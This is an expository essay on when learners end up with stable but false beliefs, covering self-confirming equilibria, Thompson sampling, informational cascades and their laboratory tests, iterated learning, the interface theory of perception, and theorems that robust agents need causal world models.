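Suppose that α = 1 and β = 2, and that her payoff is the result minus x²/2. If she believes that the slope is b, her best choice is x = b. If she believed the true slope, she would choose x = 2 and her average payoff would be 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. Suppose instead she believes that the intercept is 2 and the slope is 1. She chooses x = 1 and predicts an average result of 3. The actual average is also 3, because 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, but her average payoff is 2.5. If she were certain of her belief, she could go on like this forever, and her average result would always match her prediction. The same is true of any intercept a and slope b with a = 1 + 2b − b², such as an intercept of 1.75 and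 a slope of 1.5.

She can discover her mistake only by moving away from x = 1. At x = 2 she expects 4 but would see 5 on average, and a modest number of trials would reveal the difference. At x = 1.1 she expects 3.1 and would see 3.2 on average. The KL divergence between the two predictions grows with the square of the difference, so 100 observations at 1.1 give her only as much evidence as one at 2.

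A learner who is less than certain will move, because the noise in y shifts her estimates and she adjusts x to match. Write V for the precision of her slope estimate (one divided by its variance), A for the number of observations so far, with her prior counted as some of them, and D for the gap between her new choice of x and the average of her earlier ones. Then

new V = V + D² × A/(A + 1)

She learns the true slope only if V grows without limit, so everything depends on how fast D shrinks. Near the truth, each observation moves her slope estimate by roughly εD/V. She sets x equal to that estimate, so x moves by the same amount, and

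new D ≈ (1 + ε/V) × D

The multiplier averages one, but repeated multiplication by such numbers tends to shrink the gap. For example, a 10 per cent rise followed by a 10 per cent fall leaves 99 per cent of the original. When the gap is smaller, she learns less from each observation, so she revises her estimate less and moves x less the next time. The gap shrinks more slowly as V grows, so it is not obvious that V must stop growing, but Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto prove that it does.

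Their theorem covers every rule for choosing x that is a smooth function of the learner's estimates and their precision, at least when she is nearly certain. Let h(a, b) be the x she would choose if she knew that the intercept was a and the slope b. The rule has to satisfy

∂h/∂b ≠ h × ∂h/∂a

at the true values. To see what this means, raise the believed slope a little and lower the believed intercept by x times as much. Her prediction at the current x stays the same, so data from that x can't distinguish the two beliefs. The condition requires that she would nevertheless act differently on them. In the example h = b, so the left side is 1, the right side is 0, and the condition always holds.

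Under this condition, the probability of complete learning is zero. For all but a negligible set of true values that meet the condition, her slope estimate converges to a false value with probability one, x settles, and she correctly predicts the average result of her final choice. If the condition holds almost everywhere, she can work out before she starts that she is certain to end up with a false estimate.

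The theorem does not give the size of her error. She only ever gets a finite amount of information, so her estimate has no chance of being exactly right, though it may be close, and she always remains somewhat unsure of it. The three economists simulated 2,000 advertisers with the same prior, centred on the truth. After 5,000 periods the estimates had almost stopped changing, with 56 per cent of advertisers overestimating the intercept and 44 per cent underestimating it. Each advertiser's estimate had become stable, but repeating the learning process with another advertiser could give a different one. Such repetition would not always expose the error, because learners who all start out confident enough of the same false equilibrium belief will nearly all stay close to it.

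A learner can escape by aiming at a fixed result. If she wants y to average y\*, she chooses h = (y\* − a)/b. Two beliefs that make the same prediction at her current x then lead to the same choice, so the condition fails. For one rule of this kind, the three economists prove that a learner whose prior is concentrated near a particular true pair of values learns completely with probability close to one. Each observation shifts her estimate of the average result, and she moves x to compensate. These corrections shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t periods, so the sum of their squares grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, very slowly but without limit.

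A learner who always chooses the same x also violates the condition but learns nothing about the slope. A learner could also be corrected by outside variation, such as an experiment she is ordered to run. Among smooth rules, the exceptions to the theorem are negligible only in the topological sense of Freedman's result about priors, and one of them, aiming at a target, is very common.

### Fixed and revisable overconfidence

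A learner can reach the same false beliefs just by refusing to revise one of them. In 2018 Heidhues and co-authors published a model of a person who is certain that her ability, which serves as the intercept, is higher than it is, so she revises only her belief about the slope.

Suppose that the true values are still 1 and 2, and that she is certain the intercept is 1.75 but starts with the correct slope. She chooses x = 2, expects 5.75 and gets 5 on average. Because she is certain of her ability, she explains the shortfall by lowering her estimate of the slope to 1.625. She then makes less effort, gets 4.25 when she expected 4.39, and lowers the estimate again to about 1.54. Her estimate approaches 1.5, where she expects 4 and gets 4. A learner who averaged over all her past results would approach the same point more slowly.

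That point lies on the curve of false beliefs from the regression example, but more experiments would affect the two learners differently. The overconfident learner gives the true intercept a probability of zero. If someone made her try many values of x, her predictions would fail, but she would still change only her estimate of the slope. The learner in the regression has ruled nothing out, so enough such trials would teach her the true intercept and slope.

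### When chance picks the belief

Learners can also vary their actions by choosing partly at random. In Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933, the learner draws one hypothesis at random in each period, with the probabilities she currently gives them, and acts as if it were true. It performs well when the hypotheses include the truth. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what happens when there are two hypotheses, neither of them need be true, and they recommend different actions. Apart from borderline cases, there are three possibilities:

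- If each hypothesis fits the results of its own recommended action better than its rival does, the learner becomes certain of one of them, and chance decides which.
- If one hypothesis fits better whichever action she takes, she becomes certain of that one.
- If each hypothesis fits the results of its own recommended action worse than its rival does, she wavers between them for ever.

Their pricing model can produce the first and third cases. Suppose a firm's average sales are 7.5 − price, but it considers only two hypotheses, 12 − 2 × price and 8 − 2 × price. To maximise revenue, it should charge 3 under the first hypothesis and 2 under the second. At a price of 3, it sells 4.5 units on average, which is closer to the 6 predicted by the first hypothesis than to the 2 predicted by the second. At a price of 2, it sells 5.5, which is closer to the second hypothesis's 4 than to the first's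 8. The firm therefore ends up charging one price almost all the time. If it starts undecided, it is equally likely to settle on either price, because the two cases are symmetric. It earns an average of 13.5 at a price of 3 and 11 at a price of 2.

Now suppose that average sales are 15 − 2 × price and the hypotheses are 12 − price and 8 − price, which recommend prices of 6 and 4. At a price of 6 the firm sells 3 units, closer to the second hypothesis's prediction of 2 than to the first's prediction of 6. At a price of 4 it sells 7, closer to the first's prediction of 8 than to the second's prediction of 4. So whichever hypothesis the firm favours, its sales then give it evidence for the other. Dai and colleagues show that in this model a firm can get locked in by chance only if it overestimates how sensitive customers are to price, and can waver for ever only if it underestimates that sensitivity.

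They call the first case self-confirming, and its two outcomes are Berk–Nash equilibria. These outcomes aren't self-confirming in Levine and Fudenberg's stricter sense, because the firm's prediction is off by 1.5 units at either price, and the firm would see this if it compared its forecasts with sales. The random draws don't prevent the error because once the firm is nearly certain of one hypothesis, it almost always draws that one and almost stops experimenting.

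### Beliefs that make themselves true

The shopkeeper's customers would have paid more regardless of what she believed. But some beliefs change the facts they are about. If enough traders believe that a price will rise, they buy, and the price rises. Such a belief is self-fulfilling, meaning that it is true because people hold it.

Evans and Honkapohja (1994), in *Learning, convergence, and stability with multiple rational expectations equilibria*, studied economies in which a variable such as the price level depends partly on what people expect it to be. People estimate how the variable behaves from past data, but their forecasts affect its behaviour, so the thing they are estimating moves as they learn. Let b be the share of a disturbance that they expect to carry over from one period to the next, and T(b) the share that actually carries over when they expect b. For one choice of numbers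 in the model,

T(b) = 0.08 + 0.34b + 1.5b² − b³

A belief b is correct if T(b) = b, which happens at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If people believe the share is 0.7, the actual share is 0.71, so they revise their estimate upwards and eventually reach 0.8. If they believe it is 0.4, the actual share is 0.392, and they drift down to 0.2. Two economies that differ only in what people first believed can therefore end up with different correct beliefs.

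In the purest cases, which economists call sunspots, a variable follows some irrelevant random signal only because people expect it to. Evans and Honkapohja found that learners can converge on sunspot beliefs. But if the learners' forecasting equation has more terms than it needs, they converge from some starting points near those beliefs and move away from others.

Someone who compared forecasts with prices would find nothing wrong with a sunspot belief, because the forecasts are accurate. But the relation between signal and price would disappear if people stopped expecting it, so it is not structure if structure has to survive changes in belief. Trying an action that everyone avoids can expose a self-confirming belief, but exposing a self-fulfilling one would require enough people to change what they expect.

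### Whether a patient learner would experiment

The learner who believed the intercept was 2 and the slope was 1 considered only her immediate payoff. Someone who cared about the future might try x = 2 now and then. She would expect each trial to lower her payoff by 0.5, from 2.5 to 2. If she is wrong and finds out, she will earn an extra 0.5 in every later period.

Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how likely she thinks it is that she is wrong. Suppose she considers only her current belief and the true one, and values each period's payoff at 99 per cent of the previous period's. Even if a single trial would show her which belief is true, it would be better than staying at x = 1 only if she gave the true belief a probability of more than about 1 per cent. Smaller trials lose less payoff but provide no more information per unit of payoff lost. If she moves from 1 to 1 + d, she expects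 to lose d²/2 in payoff, and the KL divergence between the two beliefs' predictions there is also d²/2.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, prove that patience does not restore learning for any discount factor below one, that is, if the learner gives next period's payoff even slightly less weight than this period's. She does experiment, but as her belief becomes concentrated, further information loses its value, and the experiments that remain worthwhile become too small to keep V growing. In all three of their applications (advertising, pricing and monetary policy), the best policy leads to a false slope estimate, outside a negligible set of exceptions. Any rule that has a chance of complete learning in these cases is therefore worse for her than the best policy. *The ignorant monopolist redux* reports a similar result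 for a seller who maximises discounted profit. Her prices settle so quickly that she learns about demand only near her final price.

It is less clear how large a patient learner's error would be. Kaji and colleagues simulated advertisers when the true slope was 1. After 1,000 periods, the median estimate was 0.53 among those who started at 0.5 and 1.36 among those who started at 1.5. But the simulations used a discount factor of 0.6, which makes a payoff five periods away worth only 8 per cent of one today, so they are a poor guide to learners who look further ahead. The theorem about staying near a particular false belief also requires a sufficiently concentrated prior, and the required concentration may depend on the learner's patience.

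The conclusion changes for a learner who cares only about her long-run average payoff. She can keep experimenting forever, but more and more rarely, so that the average payoff she gives up falls to zero while her information grows without limit. Kaji and colleagues point out that computer scientists often judge methods such as Thompson sampling by this standard. A method can meet it and find the truth, yet anyone who discounts the future at all would do better with a method that eventually stops experimenting.

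## Learning from other learners: proofs and laboratory tests

The shopkeeper who never charged the higher price could have learned about it from a rival who did. Other people's choices can correct a learner's self-confirming belief in this way, but they can also mislead her. People who copy one another, or who know only what earlier people passed on, can come to agree even when they have very little evidence.

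### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something new. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the information behind them. An informational cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on her own information. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar model.

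Suppose a new farming method is equally likely to be good or bad, and each farmer runs a private trial that gives the right answer two times in three. A farmer who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

The first farmer follows her trial, so everyone can infer its result. If the second farmer's trial agrees with the first farmer's choice, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and she tosses the coin.

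If the first two farmers chose differently, the third can tell that their trials disagreed, so she is in the same position as the first. If both adopted the method, the first must have had a good result, and the second either had one too or tossed a coin. Two adoptions in a row have a probability of 5/9 if the method is good and 2/9 if it is bad, so the odds that it is good are 2.5 to 1. A bad result in the third farmer's own trial would only halve those odds to 1.25 to 1, so she adopts the method whatever her trial shows. The fourth farmer knows this, so she learns nothing from the third's choice. She faces the same odds and also adopts, as does everyone after her.

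If the method is good, the first two farmers start a correct cascade with probability 5/9 and a wrong one with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases the process starts again with the third farmer. The group therefore ends up with the wrong option in 2 cases out of 7. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten farmers is less than one in a thousand.

The group is right only 71 per cent of the time, however large it grows, while a farmer who relied on her own trial would be right 67 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 101 private trials would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Each group's choice is stable over time, but two separate groups considering the same method would settle on the same option only 59 per cent of the time.

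A better-informed leader can make the group less accurate. If the first farmer's trial is right 70 per cent of the time and everyone knows this, the second farmer trusts it more than her own, and the whole group copies the first farmer and is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first trial is right only 65 per cent of the time, the second farmer follows her own trial. Later farmers then have more evidence, and the group ends up right about 76 per cent of the time.

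In theory a cascade is also easy to break, because the odds stay at 2.5 to 1 even after a million people have joined it. Suppose a public report concludes that the method is bad, and such reports are right only 60 per cent of the time. The odds fall to about 1.7 to 1, and a farmer whose own trial went badly will now reject the method. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if such public evidence keeps arriving, the group eventually settles on the right option. When private signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the probability of a correct cascade after 1,000 people is 81 per cent with no public signals, 86 per cent with an average of one per 1,000 people, and 98 per cent with ten.

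### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with groups of six people and two urns. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Each participant in turn privately saw one ball from it, then publicly guessed which urn it was. A correct guess earned $2.

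Cascades did form, but people did not always join them. Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues (2010) report in *Fragility of information cascades* that participants followed the others against their own draw in about 70 per cent of the cases where, in theory, they should have. The rate rose from 64 per cent after two identical guesses to 80 per cent after five.

Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran much longer sequences, of 20 or 40 people, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. Cascades began in every sequence, but one lasted unbroken to the end in only 8 of the 116 sequences of 40 people. About 84 per cent of the people who broke a cascade had private signals against it, so their choices gave later people real information. When a cascade switched from one option to the other, it usually switched from the wrong option to the right one.

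Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found cascades harder to break. They let a second group of people, whose signals were right four times in five, watch the guesses of people whose signals were right two times in three. In theory, the better-informed people should always have followed their own signals. But those whose signals contradicted a cascade broke it only a third of the time, and only 15 per cent of the time after five or more identical guesses. Participants also became more confident as the run of identical guesses grew, although in theory the later guesses add no information.

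These findings are compatible. Even if each person has an 8 per cent chance of breaking a cascade, only about 8 per cent of cascades will survive another 30 people. The participants' growing confidence was partly justified, because people don't always follow the crowd. If people whose signals contradict the cascade join it 70 per cent of the time, and everyone else always joins, each further guess that follows the crowd is 1.125 times as likely when the crowd is right as when it is wrong. Six such guesses therefore provide about as much evidence as one private signal.

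Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments. He found that the average participant went against her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were more than two to one, although anything better than even odds would have justified doing so. In a comment with the same title, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) object that his test may find errors where there are none, because it uses estimates of the prior and the signals' accuracy even though the true values were known.

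If people do trust their own signals too much, they lose money but help those who come after them, because their choices still reveal something about what they saw. Goeree and colleagues analyse a model in which people make mistakes, more often when mistakes cost less, and everyone takes this into account. They prove that every choice then carries some information and that the group's belief converges on the truth.

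### Choices and results that are hard to interpret

People can also fail to learn from one another even when everyone keeps using their own information. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 how this can happen if people want different things. Suppose a new road is either fast and dull or slow and scenic. Commuters take it if they think it is fast and tourists if they think it is scenic, but an onlooker can't tell commuters from tourists. At some shared belief about the road, drivers may be equally likely to take it whether it is fast or scenic. The onlooker then learns nothing from the traffic, and the shared belief stops changing. Economists call this confounded learning.

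*Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies people who see the results of earlier choices but not the choices themselves. For example, a farmer may see her neighbours' harvests without knowing how they planted. Suppose the soil suits either deep or shallow planting, and a crop succeeds 80 per cent of the time at the right depth and 40 per cent at the wrong one. If farmers all think the two soils are equally likely, each follows her own private signal. If those signals are right 90 per cent of the time on either soil, 76 per cent of crops succeed whichever soil it is, so farmers learn nothing about the soil from the harvests.

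If the farmers had no private signals, they would all plant the way the shared belief favoured. Their neighbours would then know how they had planted, and could learn about the soil from whether 80 or 40 per cent of crops succeeded. A cascade in this model would therefore correct itself, unlike the cascade with the farming method.

Danenberg and Wolitzky prove more generally that when success depends on matching the choice to the circumstances, people with very noisy private signals can learn the truth from almost any starting belief. If the signals are precise enough, the confounded belief becomes stable, and learning fails for a range of starting beliefs. People's long-run results can therefore get worse as their private information improves. They get better again only when private signals are so good that nobody needs to learn from others.

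Precise signals can also cause confounding when the choice and the circumstances have opposite effects on the result. For example, a parent who sees few sick children may not know whether the disease is mild or whether it is highly infectious but most parents have vaccinated their children.

Tiny misunderstandings can prevent learning whether people see all of the earlier choices or only some. In *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021) consider people who decide in turn whether to use a new product of unknown safety. If they even slightly underestimate how willing others are to take risks, they eventually become certain that the product has the highest possible level of safety, however dangerous it really is.

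This happens because people rely less on their private signals as the shared belief grows stronger, so each choice carries less information. Suppose people are nearly sure that the product is moderately safe. They expect 60 per cent of people to use it if they are right, and 60.1 per cent if it is extremely safe, because private signals would then be slightly more favourable. But people are a little bolder than everyone thinks, and 61 per cent use it. That is closer to 60.1 than to 60, so the evidence seems to favour extreme safety. As the information in people's choices shrinks towards zero, even a small misjudgement of their boldness will eventually outweigh it.

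An earlier version of the work, *Stability and Robustness in Misspecified Learning Models* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020), also shows that people who slightly overestimate others' willingness to take risks become certain that safety is at its lowest level. If they underestimate how much people differ in this willingness, their beliefs may never settle. The slowdown in learning is essential to these results. Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser found that in a class of models without this slowdown, people still learn the truth if their misunderstanding is small enough.

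### Chains of learners

People often learn a story or a language from someone who learned it from someone else, which researchers call iterated learning. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain of learners who all have the same prior and see only data produced by the previous learner. Each learner applies Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior probability, and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

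Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. To see why, suppose that one learner holds each hypothesis h with exactly its prior probability P(h). The data she produces then have the probabilities P(d) that appear in Bayes' rule, so for the next learner

P(next learner holds h) = Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h)

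where the sums run over all possible data d. Once the probabilities match the prior, they stay there. A standard theorem about random processes shows that they will also get there from any starting point, as long as the chain can move from any hypothesis to any other and doesn't cycle through them in a fixed order.

Suppose there are two hypotheses, A and B, with prior probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Each learner passes on a single observation, which matches her hypothesis 80 per cent of the time. A learner who sees an observation that matches A gives A a probability of 0.90, and one who sees an observation that matches B gives A a probability of 0.37. If the previous learner held B, the next one therefore picks A with probability

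0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.37 ≈ 0.475

By the same reasoning, a learner who follows someone with hypothesis A picks B with probability 0.204. In the long run, the chain's share of time on A is

0.475 / (0.475 + 0.204) ≈ 0.70

The result of this calculation does not depend on which rule is true. If B is true and the first learner sees one real observation, she picks B with probability 0.52. The probability falls to 0.37 for the second learner, 0.32 for the third and 0.31 for the fourth. If each learner passed on more observations, the decline would take longer but would still end at 0.30. A single chain never settles on one rule, but across many parallel chains, the share on A would stay close to 70 per cent.

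The result changes if each learner picks the most probable hypothesis instead of choosing at random. With the same numbers, each learner always picks the hypothesis that matches her observation, so the chain spends half its time on each hypothesis. If the prior probability of A were above 0.8, a learner would pick A whatever she saw, and so would everyone after her.

Kalish, Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky tested the theorem's prediction on 288 students, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars of different lengths and learned what height of vertical bar went with each. The student's answers in a final test became the training examples for the next student in the chain, though none of the students knew this. The first student in each chain learned from examples in which height rose steadily with length, fell steadily, followed a U-shaped curve or was random.

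Earlier experiments had shown that people find steadily rising relations easiest to learn. Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on a rising line, three settled on a falling line and one didn't settle. Only two of the eight chains that began with a falling line settled on it. Nine students per chain are too few to show that the chains had fully converged, but the original examples had clearly lost most of their influence.

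Griffiths and Kalish were mainly interested in languages. A language has no outside fact to match, so convergence to the learners' prior need not be an error. But if a chain passes on a factual claim, such as whether a herb cures fever, its members will in the long run be no more accurate than if they had guessed from their prior. That prior need not be innate and can reflect limited memory or earlier experience.

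### Adding fresh evidence

Chains become more accurate if their members also observe the world. In the example with two hypotheses, suppose B is true and each learner sees one real observation as well as the one from her predecessor, and trusts both equally. The chain then spends about 50 per cent of its time on B, instead of 30 per cent without real observations. With ten real observations per learner, it spends about 97 per cent of its time on B.

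Passing on the evidence itself also helps. If each learner adds one real observation to a record that all later learners can read, a typical record of 20 observations has 16 that match B and 4 that match A. Anyone who reads it will give odds of about 7 million to one in favor of the true rule, B.

Groups that are prone to cascades can get a similar benefit if the first members choose before seeing anyone else's choice. Later members can then learn from many independent choices instead of two or three. Regular public test results for the new product would keep providing information after people's choices had stopped revealing much, so slightly misjudging others' boldness would matter less. The farmers who can't interpret their neighbours' harvests already have plenty of fresh evidence, so they need to find out how their neighbours planted rather than see more harvests.

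## Proofs about when success requires an accurate model

Many rules last because they lead to success, whether or not they are true. Natural selection keeps ways of perceiving that lead to more offspring, and markets keep firms that earn more. Some theorems suggest that such rules need not resemble the world, while others suggest that they must.

### Perception tuned to payoff

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his co-authors argue that the senses work like a computer desktop, whose icons are useful but look nothing like what happens inside the machine. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains this "interface theory" with the example of a frog that lays its eggs in pools, where they die if the water is too fresh or too salty.

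Suppose there are eleven equally common levels of salinity, with payoffs from freshest to saltiest of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, and two frogs that each see pools in only two colours. The first frog sees levels 1 to 5 as red and levels 6 to 11 as green. Its average payoff is 9.2 from red pools and 11 from green ones, so the colours hardly help. The second frog sees levels 4 to 8 as green and all others as red, and its average payoff is 17.6 from green pools and 4 from red ones. When each frog chooses between two random pools, the first gets 10.6 on average and the second 13.6. Selection therefore favours the second frog, even though it can't tell the freshest pool from the saltiest.

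The second frog's green does track something real, whether the salinity is in the middle range, but the frog can't see the order of the levels. This is only because it has so few colours. With eleven colours, it could see both the order and the best pools.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, proves a theorem about a different contest, between two strategies with the same senses. The "truth" strategy scores each percept by the payoff of the state of the world that most probably caused it. The "fitness-only" strategy scores each percept by the average payoff of all the states that could have caused it, weighted by their probabilities. Each strategy then picks the percept with the highest score.

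In their example there are three foods and two percepts, which could be smells:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of smell A | Chance of smell B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Smell A most probably comes from food 2 and smell B from food 3, so the truth strategy chooses A and gets 5 on average. But B comes from food 1 20% of the time, which raises its average payoff to 6.6, so the fitness-only strategy chooses B.

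The fitness-only strategy by definition picks the percept with the highest average payoff, so the truth strategy can never do better and can match it only by picking the same percept. Prakash and colleagues count how often the two picks would coincide with n percepts if payoffs and priors were arbitrary. They conclude that the fitness-only strategy drives the truth strategy to extinction with probability at least (n − 3)/(n − 1). This lower bound is a third for four percepts and 98 per cent for a hundred.

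The count assumes that the strategies agree only by coincidence, but there is often a reason for their agreement. If each percept could come from only one state of the world, the strategies would always agree, no matter how many percepts there were.

The winner needs accurate probabilities for all three foods to work out the 6.6, so it is also odd to call the result a defeat for truth. A person who had those probabilities and wanted the best meal would make the same choice. The theorem shows that acting on one's best guess and ignoring the other possibilities lowers the payoff, but not that false beliefs do better than true ones. The frog is better evidence for the interface theory, because its senses do discard the order of the levels.

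A companion paper, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020), argues that payoffs rarely preserve such structure. If someone assigned eleven different payoffs to the eleven levels at random, the payoffs would rise or fall steadily from the lowest level to the highest only about once in 20 million tries. Real payoffs are less random, because similar salinities usually have similar effects, but payoffs with a single peak in the middle still don't preserve the order of the levels.

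### False beliefs that change what rivals do

The frog's pools don't react to what it believes, but people in a competition respond to the behaviour a belief causes, so a false belief can help whoever holds it. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2020, last revised 2025), He and Libgober ask when misspecified learners can invade a population of correctly specified ones.

In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product and choose how much to make. Suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus the firms' total output, apart from noise. If both managers know how output affects the price, each firm makes 4 units and earns 4 × 4 = 16.

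Now suppose a few managers are certain that an extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5, when it really lowers it by 1. They learn everything else about demand from the prices they see. Such a manager ends up making 6 units, and a well-informed rival does best to cut back to 3. The profit per unit is then 12 − 9 = 3, so she earns 18 and her rival earns 9. The well-informed managers mostly meet one another and earn 16, so the misinformed ones do better. The misinformed manager sees nothing wrong, because she believes the profit per unit is 7.5 minus half of total output, which correctly predicts 3.

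Her error commits her to making a lot whatever happens, so her rival makes less. If every manager shared the error, nobody would cut back, and each would make 4.8 units and earn only about 11.5.

The advantage also depends on rivals recognising whom they face. He and Libgober show that well-informed players who correctly anticipate their opponents' choices cannot earn less than misinformed players if there is only one game to play and nobody can tell the two groups apart. This is because both groups face the same opponents, and the well-informed players choose the best response.

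It also wouldn't help a manager just to consider false values alongside the true one, because the data could then lead her to the truth. A false model can reliably displace the correct one in this kind of setting only if it rules out something the correct model allows.

Learning can make a false model more competitive. A manager with one fixed belief about demand can't adapt when the most profitable belief differs between markets. Under conditions given by He and Libgober, no fixed belief can beat the correct model, but a false model whose users learn from data can, because they settle on a different profitable error in each market. Some false models do badly when rare but well when common, because their users learn more profitable errors from playing one another. All these results assume that beliefs settle long before the number of people using each model changes.

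### Many goals and one set of senses

A frog that sees only whether a pool suits its eggs can't reliably tell which pools contain food. The larvae it eats live in fresh water, but the freshest and saltiest pools both look red to it. In 2012 Hoffman and Manish Singh considered whether perception would become more accurate if it served more goals, and saw no reason in principle why it should.

Berke and colleagues tested the idea by simulating evolution with eleven levels of a resource and two colours. They left out payoffs that rise or fall steadily, since these would favour perception that keeps the order of the levels anyway. Ordered perception came to dominate in 8 per cent of simulations with one payoff function, 12 per cent with five, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000. Two payoff functions were enough if they were very different. When they overlapped by only about 10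 per cent, ordered perception came to dominate in every simulation.

This result requires senses that stay the same when goals change. If hunger altered how the pools looked, the frog could have one distorted view for eating and another for laying eggs. Psychologists disagree about how far goals can alter perception, and Berke and colleagues make their argument only for the case where goals can't alter it. Their standard of accuracy is also modest, since an animal can meet it by seeing only whether a level is in the lower or upper half.

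Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a theorem that covers both the frog with one goal and the frog with many. For any two states of the world v and w, let

σ²(v, w) = the average over tasks f of (f(v) − f(w))²

where f(v) is the payoff of state v in task f. Suppose the animal has to estimate payoffs from its percepts. Its expected squared error is then a weighted sum of σ² over all the pairs of states that look the same to it, and every weight is positive. It can merge two states at no cost if σ² is zero for them, and any other merger costs something. So the best perception, if the animal has enough percepts, keeps apart all the states that its tasks distinguish.

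For laying eggs, levels 1 and 11 have the same payoff, as do 2 and 10, and so on, so the frog needs six percepts. If it also eats larvae that live only at the three freshest levels, it needs nine. A task in which every level had a different payoff would require eleven. Adding a task never reduces the number of percepts needed. If the frog has fewer percepts than it needs, it does best by merging the states whose differences matter least.

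Even eleven percepts might not reveal the order of the levels, because the frog could see them as eleven unrelated colours. Dalla Riva recounts a 2015 objection by the vision scientist Barton Anderson that helps explain why order matters. An animal that senses only that its salt level is bad doesn't know whether to look for salt or water.

### What coping with change requires

An agent could distinguish every barometer reading and still believe that the needle causes the weather. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask when success rules out such a mistake. They measure success by regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the average reward the agent gets.

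Suppose an agent is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Compared with leaving it at home, carrying it gains 3 if it rains and loses 1 if it stays dry. Rain follows low air pressure 80 per cent of the time and high pressure 20 per cent of the time, and low and high pressure are equally common. The agent can't see the barometer, but someone tells it that a child has pushed the needle to "low". The chance of rain is still 50 per cent, but an agent that thought the needle caused the weather would act as if it were 80 per cent.

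An observer can tell these agents apart by offering them a mixture of two situations. With probability m, the child pushes the needle and the weather takes its course. Otherwise, a machine guarantees a dry day. If q is the chance of rain after the child pushes the needle, carrying the umbrella gains on average

m × (3q − (1 − q)) − (1 − m) = 4mq − 1

The best decision changes at m = 1/(4q). An agent that starts carrying the umbrella at m = 0.5 acts as if the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and one that starts at about 0.31 acts as if it is 80 per cent. The second agent has regret because it carries the umbrella in some cases when leaving it at home would be better.

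The proof works in the same way. An observer changes one variable while holding the others fixed, and looks for the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. The observer can then work out which variables affect which, and how strongly. If the agent may have a little regret, the answer is approximate. With regret of up to 0.1 in the umbrella example, an agent facing a true chance of 50 per cent could act as if the chance were anywhere from 45 to 56 per cent. When the regret is small, the error grows in proportion to it. The observer may also miss weak causes.

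The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- the agent's decision doesn't affect the conditions that determine its payoff, just as an umbrella doesn't affect the weather;
- no single decision is best in every environment;
- regret stays low for every local change to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and for every random mixture of such changes.

The result also fails for a negligible set of finely balanced environments. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop the first assumption, which they made mainly to simplify the proof. They also prove a converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good decision after any such change.

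In the theorem, an agent "has learned" a causal model if its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct one. An agent that looked up the right decision for every possible change in an enormous table would qualify, even if it never reasoned about causes. The theorem also doesn't cover some kinds of change, including changes in how cases are selected. Such selection created the false link between disease and projection in the X-ray experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

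The result also limits what a learner can achieve by observation alone. A learner who knows only how often two things occur together usually can't tell which causes the other, and more data of the same kind won't help. So without further assumptions, no method can guarantee low regret under every change.

### What pursuing many goals requires

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose actions change its surroundings, as a robot's do. The agent can see the complete state of a finite environment and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent receives goals that may involve up to n steps in sequence, and it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

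Suppose a lever opens a door 30 per cent of the time. The agent has to pull it 100 times, and can choose between two ways to succeed: the door opens more than r times, or it opens at most r times. If r is 10, the agent should choose "more than 10". If r is 60, it should choose "at most 60". A perfect agent changes its choice at r = 30, which reveals the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover every such probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

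√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the lever, with n = 101, the permitted error is about 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. An agent can therefore fail often and still need an accurate model, if its goals are long enough. But it may know nothing about rare events, because when P is 0.001, the permitted error for a perfect agent is more than four times P.

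By contrast, an agent whose goals extend only to the next step has to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour on such goals reveals nothing definite about the probabilities, so such behaviour doesn't require a model.

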